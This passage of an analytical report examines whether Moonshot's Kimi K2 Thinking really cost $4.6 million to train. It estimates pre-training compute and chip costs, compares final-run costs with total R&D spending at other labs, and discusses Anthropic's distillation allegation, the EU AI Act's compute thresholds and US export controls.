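Three times $4.6 million is indeed less than a fifth of the GPT-4 estimate. But the $4.6 million figure is unverified, so it can't prove anything, and the allowance for error covers only one way it could be misleading. The essay gives no reason to think that a factor of three is enough. If the source counted only a single run and left out everything that led up to it, the full cost could be far more than three times as high.

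Low prices may have made the low training cost easier to believe. The South China Morning Post calculated that K2 Thinking was six to ten times cheaper to use through Moonshot's API than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. A low price is poor evidence of a low training cost, because a company can charge little for a model that was expensive to develop, for instance to win customers. Zhang Ruiwang, an IT system architect in Beijing, said in the same story that Chinese developers have to compete on cost because their models still lag behind the best American ones overall.

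### Yang's answer

Moonshot responded a few days after CNBC's report, in a question session on LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about language models, on 10 November US time (11 November in China). Yang Zhilin and his co-founders Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin answered questions for three hours, and Deep News reported about 200 questions. According to Lv, when asked about the $4.6 million, Yang replied that it "is not an official number" and that the cost of training is hard to quantify because "a major part is research and experiments".

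Yang's answer was less of a denial than some headlines implied. Calling the number unofficial means that Moonshot did not issue it, but it could still be correct. Yang did not call it false or offer another. He also did not say which stage of training it might cover, so CNBC's source could have meant the post-training of K2 Thinking, the whole training of K2, or something else.

The second half of his answer shows that he counts research and experiments as training costs, and he calls them a major part of the total. By that definition, the final training run alone would greatly understate the cost. Yang responded to a question about the $4.6 million figure by pointing to a large cost that is hard to count, so it is reasonable to infer that he thought the figure was too low for the total. But he did not say so, and he did not estimate how much the research and experiments cost.

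The difficulty Yang described also applies only to the total cost. A company can count the hours its chips spent on one training run, and DeepSeek had published such a count for V3. Yang could presumably have done the same for K2 and chose not to. Moonshot had little to gain from correcting a number that made it look efficient, so his not calling it false is only weak evidence that it was true.

Moonshot AI's own summary of the session included its answers on speed, image input, writing style, context length and the design of K3, but left out its answer on cost, which the press had quoted widely.

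### Chips and rejected designs

Other answers in the session help to explain what Yang meant by research and experiments, but they come from press accounts that differ in their wording. In zhangxinyue's version, Yang says that no single figure can capture the cost because it includes exploration, failed experiments and endless iteration. Lv's version is close in meaning. The accounts also contain mistakes. The team discussed an attention design called Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which zhangxinyue expanded as "Kernel Attention Dual Architecture" and Deep News as "Key-Dependent Attention". The accounts are therefore more reliable for what the team talked about than for its exact words.

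The clearest example of research cost is the choice of optimizer, the procedure that sets how much each weight changes at each training step. Moonshot used Muon, which few others had tried on large models. According to zhangxinyue, Zhou said the team had eliminated dozens of other optimizers first. The team tested candidates on small models and checked how the results changed with size, because a method that works on a small model can fail on a large one. It also tested each change to the architecture separately before scaling it up, and Wu said the team stopped scaling at any sign of instability.

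Each of these tests uses computing time, and most of the candidates never reach the released model. If the $4.6 million covers only the final run, it leaves out what Moonshot spent on the search that produced Muon. This weakens the argument in UNU's essay, which names Muon as one of the innovations that made the model so cheap, though Muon may well have lowered the cost of the final run.

Moonshot's H800 chips are a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections between chips to comply with US export rules. The team said it linked them with InfiniBand, a fast network for large computing clusters. Deep News reported that Moonshot had fewer chips than the industry's giants and tried to get the most out of each one. None of the accounts gives the number of chips. Working out the cost would also require knowing how long they ran, because a small cluster that runs for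 months can cost as much as a large one that runs for weeks.

KMJournal reported a stronger statement, in which a company representative told the session that Moonshot had trained the model "at a much lower cost than American companies". The article linked the account that posted this to Wu because of its username. If the quotation is accurate, a co-founder publicly endorsed the claim that the model was cheap to train, though not the specific figure.

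There are good reasons to doubt the remark. Lv, zhangxinyue and Deep News all covered the answers on cost and chips, and none of them mentions it, although it would have been the most newsworthy thing Moonshot said about money. KMJournal also made errors elsewhere. It credited the savings partly to KDA, the company's linear attention design, which reduces the work needed for long texts. But Moonshot AI described KDA in its summary as a likely part of K3, the next model. The article's subheading also gives K2 Thinking's cost as $1.1 million less than DeepSeek-V3's, but the article's own figures differ by $0.97 million. The remark could be a loose paraphrase of the comment about having fewer chips, and it is too uncertain to use as evidence of what Moonshot claimed.

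### The objection about the last run

Skeptics argue that such figures cover at most the final training run, and that comparing them with an American company's total spending is misleading. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, raised this objection to DeepSeek-V3's figure in January 2025. The same mistake was easy to make with K2 Thinking. SiliconANGLE, for instance, compared the $4.6 million with the "hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars" that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic spend to develop and train their models.

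Suppose, for example, that two companies each spend $100 million on experiments and $5 million on a final run. If one reports only the final run and the other reports everything, the first appears to be 21 times as efficient, although they spent the same amount. Yang's answer supports the objection, since he described research and experiments as a major part of the cost. But the objection assumes that the $4.6 million was the cost of the final run. Neither Yang nor CNBC's source, as quoted, said that, and people who read the figure that way are mostly reasoning from DeepSeek's example.

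The cost of a final training run can still matter, especially to companies trying to catch up. Moonshot took most of K2's design from DeepSeek-V3, so it did not have to repeat all of DeepSeek's research. Another company could now adopt Muon without first testing dozens of alternatives. For such a company, the price of one successful run is closer to what it would have to pay in total, though it would still need some experiments of its own. A low figure would then show that following the leaders is cheap. But the claim that money no longer protects the leading companies depends on the cost of getting there first, and the figure would provide little evidence about that.

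Lambert's review of the model, Interconnects' *5 Thoughts on Kimi K2 Thinking*, does not mention the $4.6 million figure. He estimated that the best open models were at least four to six months behind the best closed ones in raw performance, but said the gap looks smaller because Chinese companies release their models faster. He also thought open models were putting serious pressure on the prices American companies could charge. That pressure comes from the price customers pay to use K2 Thinking, so it does not depend on how much Moonshot spent on training.

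## What $4.6 million could have paid for

CNBC's report does not specify which costs the $4.6 million covered, but Moonshot published enough about K2, the base model, for outsiders to estimate what its pre-training cost. The estimate below is this report's own, not Moonshot's. It suggests $4.6 million could have paid for pre-training if the run was efficient or the chips were cheap. The full cost of developing the model was probably several times higher.

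### Pre-training K2

For every token in its training text, a model performs about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. K2 has 32.6 billion active parameters, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × 32.6 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

An H800 chip performs at most 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Training runs reach only a fraction of that speed, called utilization, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. At 25 per cent utilization, K2's pre-training would take about 3.4 million chip-hours, or $6.8 million at $2 an hour. A cluster of 2,048 chips would finish in about ten weeks.

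Moonshot has not published its utilization or what it paid for chips. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, assumed 15 to 35 per cent and $1.50 to $3 when they estimated training costs at other Chinese companies. Those ranges give the following costs for K2's pre-training, in millions of dollars:

| Utilization | Chip-hours | At $1.50 an hour | At $2 | At $3 |
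|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5.7 million | 8.5 | 11.4 | 17.0 |
| 25% | 3.4 million | 5.1 | 6.8 | 10.2 |
| 35% | 2.4 million | 3.7 | 4.9 | 7.3 |

Only the cheapest combination costs less than $4.6 million. At $2 an hour, that sum buys 2.3 million chip-hours, and Moonshot would have needed 37 per cent utilization to finish in that time. At $1.50 an hour, 28 per cent would have been enough. Denain and Wu's ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so values outside them are possible. Applying their probability distributions to K2 gives a median cost of $7.9 million and about a one in ten chance that the run cost $4.6 million or less. A cost of $4.6 million is therefore plausible for pre-training alone, but at the low end.

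These numbers depend on the precision of the arithmetic, because an H800 calculates faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. According to *Kimi K2*, the Kimi Team stored some intermediate results in an 8-bit format but did not calculate in it, because early tests had shown a risk of worse performance, so the 16-bit speed is the right one. Someone who mistakenly assumed 8-bit arithmetic, with 25 per cent utilization and $2 an hour, would get about $4.5 million. That may be a coincidence, but it means an outsider could have arrived at a number like CNBC's.

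Other details in the team's report raise or lower the estimate. The run had no loss spikes, sudden jumps in prediction error that can force a team to return to an earlier copy of the model and repeat work. But to save memory, the team discarded some intermediate results and recalculated them later, which takes chip time without adding to the useful FLOP. The team also describes a late stage of 460 billion tokens, which adds 3 per cent to the cost if the 15.5 trillion doesn't already include it.

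### A check against DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek trained V3, whose design K2 largely follows, on the same type of chip and published its chip-hours. It counted 2.788 million H800 hours for the whole training run and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, which gives its well-known figure of $5.576 million. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.66 million of those hours. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so the same formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, which means DeepSeek reached about 35 per cent of the chips' 16-bit speed.

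DeepSeek did much of the computation for V3's pre-training in the faster 8-bit format. K2 needed about 8 per cent less computation than V3, but to pre-train it for $4.6 million at the same hourly price per chip, Moonshot would have had to get slightly more computation from each chip with 16-bit arithmetic than DeepSeek did with 8-bit. That would have been impressive engineering, so if the $4.6 million is right and refers to pre-training, a price below $2 per chip-hour is an easier explanation.

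### Pre-training, post-training or both

The $4.6 million cited by CNBC's source might be the cost of K2 Thinking's extra post-training rather than of pre-training. Moonshot has not disclosed how much computation that post-training used. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which has much lower utilization than pre-training because the chips spend most of their time generating text. Denain and Wu put this utilization at 5 to 20 per cent in the body of their article and 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix. At 5 per cent, 2.3 million chip-hours would provide about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 14 per cent of the computation in K2's pre-training. That is a lot of reinforcement learning, but not an absurd amount for a model whose main selling point is long chains of reasoning and tool use.

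Taken most literally, CNBC's sentence means that $4.6 million paid for all of K2 Thinking's training, from the start of pre-training to the finished model. This reading fits the arithmetic worst, because pre-training would have had to cost even less than $4.6 million.

### The final run as a share of the total

DeepSeek explicitly excluded earlier research and experiments from its $5.576 million figure. Yang referred to the same kind of cost when asked about the $4.6 million, but he gave no amount. The best available evidence of its size comes from other companies.

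MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI developers, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu compared a year of that spending at each company with the estimated cost of training the models it released over a year-long period starting one quarter later. They included the lag because companies pay for a model's development months before its release. They estimated the training costs using the same conversion from FLOP to dollars as above, then added an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

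| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs | $4.6 million divided by that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $48 million |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $37 million |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $20 million |

The last column is only an illustration. It assumes that the $4.6 million was the cost of the final run and that Moonshot divided its spending as one of these companies did. There is no direct evidence for either assumption. The shares also cover all of a company's models for a year, and one experiment can benefit several models, so nobody can say exactly how much of Moonshot's research belongs to K2 Thinking.

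The shares are uncertain. The companies reported their total spending, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. For MiniMax, a large part of that cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which they estimate at $5 million to $51 million. Without the company's Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent, but this is too low because the total still includes research on those models. Even so, final runs accounted for well under half of the spending at all three companies, which differ greatly in size.

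The experiments Moonshot has described would not add up to $20 million. To choose the number of attention heads, the Kimi Team trained small models with up to 9 × 10^20 FLOP each, or about $2,000 per model at 25 per cent utilization and $2 per GPU-hour. The team also tested the optimizer Muon on a model with 9 billion active parameters. Some of the values the model used to relate tokens to each other grew so large that they threatened to make training unstable, so the team scaled down the weights responsible whenever the values passed a limit. If the Muon test used a trillion tokens, it cost about $120,000. Moonshot could have run dozens of tests like these for less than the price of the final run.

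A company's research bill also includes work it doesn't publish, such as unreleased models, failed large-scale attempts and generating synthetic data. It includes idle time too. A company that rents 2,048 chips for a year at $2 an hour each pays $36 million, whether or not it keeps them busy. K2's pre-training, at the central estimate of $6.8 million, would account for 19 per cent of that. Moonshot's number of chips is unknown, but the example shows how a company can spend several times the cost of its final run without any single experiment being expensive.

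In January 2026 Zhang Yutong, Moonshot's president, said that Kimi had used only 1 per cent of the resources of the top American laboratories, according to DoNews' *Kimi*, a page of news summaries. This gives a rough indication of the company's total spending. One per cent of OpenAI's $5 billion would be $50 million, close to the top of the illustrative range and 11 times the CNBC figure. But "resources" could mean chips, money or staff, and she was making a point about efficiency rather than reporting spending, so the match with the illustrative range may be a coincidence.

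These totals cover only computing. They leave out salaries, a large expense for any AI developer, and the cost of buying, collecting and checking data. The Kimi Team employed people to label data and write test prompts. It also built a system that can run code in more than 10,000 isolated environments at once, which requires ordinary servers as well as AI chips. The totals can also leave out hardware that a company owns. Z.ai's disclosed figure, for example, covers fees paid to outside computing providers but not the full cost of its own machines.

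### Whether a follower can skip the research

A company that follows the leaders might need much less research than OpenAI. If half of Moonshot's computing budget had gone into final runs, a $4.6 million run would mean a total budget of only $9.2 million. Denain and Wu tested this idea with the three companies they studied. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI did, as the idea predicts, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. They concluded that estimates for three companies, with such wide margins of error, could not settle the question.

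Moonshot's share could plausibly be higher than OpenAI's because it borrowed DeepSeek's design, but it is unlikely to be close to 100 per cent because Moonshot did its own work on Muon.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses Moonshot of a less legitimate shortcut. It alleges that Moonshot improved its own model with more than 3.4 million exchanges with Anthropic's model, Claude, collected through hundreds of fraudulent accounts. Training one model on another's output is called distillation. Developers routinely do it with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid others to do it with Claude, and Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China. Anthropic made similar accusations against MiniMax (over 13 million exchanges) and DeepSeek (over 150,000).

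According to Anthropic, Moonshot's requests focused on reasoning with tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer and interpreting images, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's chains of reasoning. Anthropic says it identified Moonshot from data attached to the requests, which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It did not publish that data, so outsiders cannot check the match. Anthropic competes with Moonshot and campaigns for tighter export controls, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but it also has better access to the evidence than anyone else outside Moonshot.

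Several of the alleged targets match K2 Thinking's strengths, but Anthropic gave no dates for the campaign and did not name a Kimi model. K2 Thinking can't read images, but K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, can, so at least part of the campaign was probably meant for a later model. The Kimi Team says it used its earlier model K1.5 and specialist in-house models to write example answers for K2. That account comes from the accused company and covers only the base model, so it doesn't clear K2 Thinking either.

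Even if Moonshot trained K2 Thinking on Claude's answers, the estimate for pre-training would barely change. At a generous 10,000 tokens per exchange, 3.4 million exchanges come to 34 billion tokens, or 0.2 per cent of K2's training text. Distillation would have helped in post-training, where a fairly small number of good examples can teach a model how to plan or use a tool. It could have spared Moonshot some of the work of inventing tasks and finding out which training methods succeed. At 50 cents each, the exchanges would have cost a modest $1.7 million. Any savings from distillation would depend on another company having already paid to build the stronger model.

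Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the White House separately accused Moonshot of improperly using Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable model to create Kimi K3, and threatened sanctions. Kimi K3 was released eight months after K2 Thinking, and the accusation is not evidence about how Moonshot built the earlier model.

### Compute thresholds and export controls

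The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, which gives its developer extra safety duties. Under the Act's preamble, this total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as well as pre-training. K2's pre-training used about 30 per cent of the threshold. K2 Thinking would have passed it only if the other stages used more than twice as much compute as pre-training, which is unlikely.

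Counting all R&D compute could give a different answer. At $2 an hour, the illustrative $20 million to $48 million would buy 10 to 24 million chip-hours. At 25 per cent utilization, that is 0.9 to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is roughly at or above the threshold. The real number would probably be lower, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs. But the threshold is meant for one model, so comparing it with a company's total compute can easily lead to the wrong conclusion about whether the rules apply.

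Later Kimi models come closer to the EU's compute threshold. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that Moonshot made K2.5 by continuing K2's pre-training with about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. That brings the total to about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the added training would cost $6.6 million on the central assumptions used for K2. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that K3 has 104 billion active parameters. Pre-training K3 on about 16 trillion tokens of text, only slightly more than K2 had, would pass the threshold and cost around $22 million.

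Arguments about export controls depend much more on total compute. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China to slow Chinese AI development. If a few million dollars' worth of chip time can produce a model like K2 Thinking, the controls can look futile, since 2,048 H800s could provide 2.3 million GPU-hours in less than seven weeks. Anthropic disagrees, arguing that Chinese progress depends in significant part on capabilities taken from American models, and that taking them at scale also requires advanced chips.

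The argument that export controls are futile is weak even without the accusation of distillation. The controls are unlikely to stop a company with a few thousand chips from completing one training run, but they can limit how many ideas it tests beforehand and how many customers it serves afterwards. LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* reports that in 2026 Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers after K3's release, to keep enough computing power for existing ones. That shortage may reflect sudden demand as much as export controls, but it shows that a company can train a strong model and still be short of chips.

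Moonshot has had less trouble raising money. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls*, notes that export controls restrict chips but not capital, and that Western banks were involved in the company's planned listing.

### What Moonshot has disclosed since

In December 2025, less than two months after K2 Thinking came out, an internal Moonshot letter reported a $500 million funding round and cash reserves of more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion), according to DoNews' summaries. Moonshot planned to spend the money on more chips and on developing K3. Even if one training run cost only the reported $4.6 million, the company held about 300 times that amount in cash.

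LatePost, a Chinese business publication, reported in September 2026 that Moonshot had filed confidentially to list in Hong Kong. Moonshot declined to comment. By October, the company had completed its last private funding round at a valuation of about $50 billion and planned to raise up to $5 billion by listing in the first quarter of 2027, according to a Bloomberg report cited in 金融界's *月之暗面冲刺港股，智谱、MiniMax深度回调，大模型的“稀缺性溢价”还能撑多久？* (2026).

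A confidential filing keeps the accounts private for now, but Moonshot will have to publish a prospectus before it sells shares. Hong Kong prospectuses normally cover three financial years, so this one should include 2025, when Moonshot released both K2 and K2 Thinking. If it reports R&D computing costs, as MiniMax's and Z.ai's did, outsiders could replace the borrowed proportions above with Moonshot's own. They would still have to estimate the cost of training K2 Thinking unless Moonshot also published the chip-hours it used.
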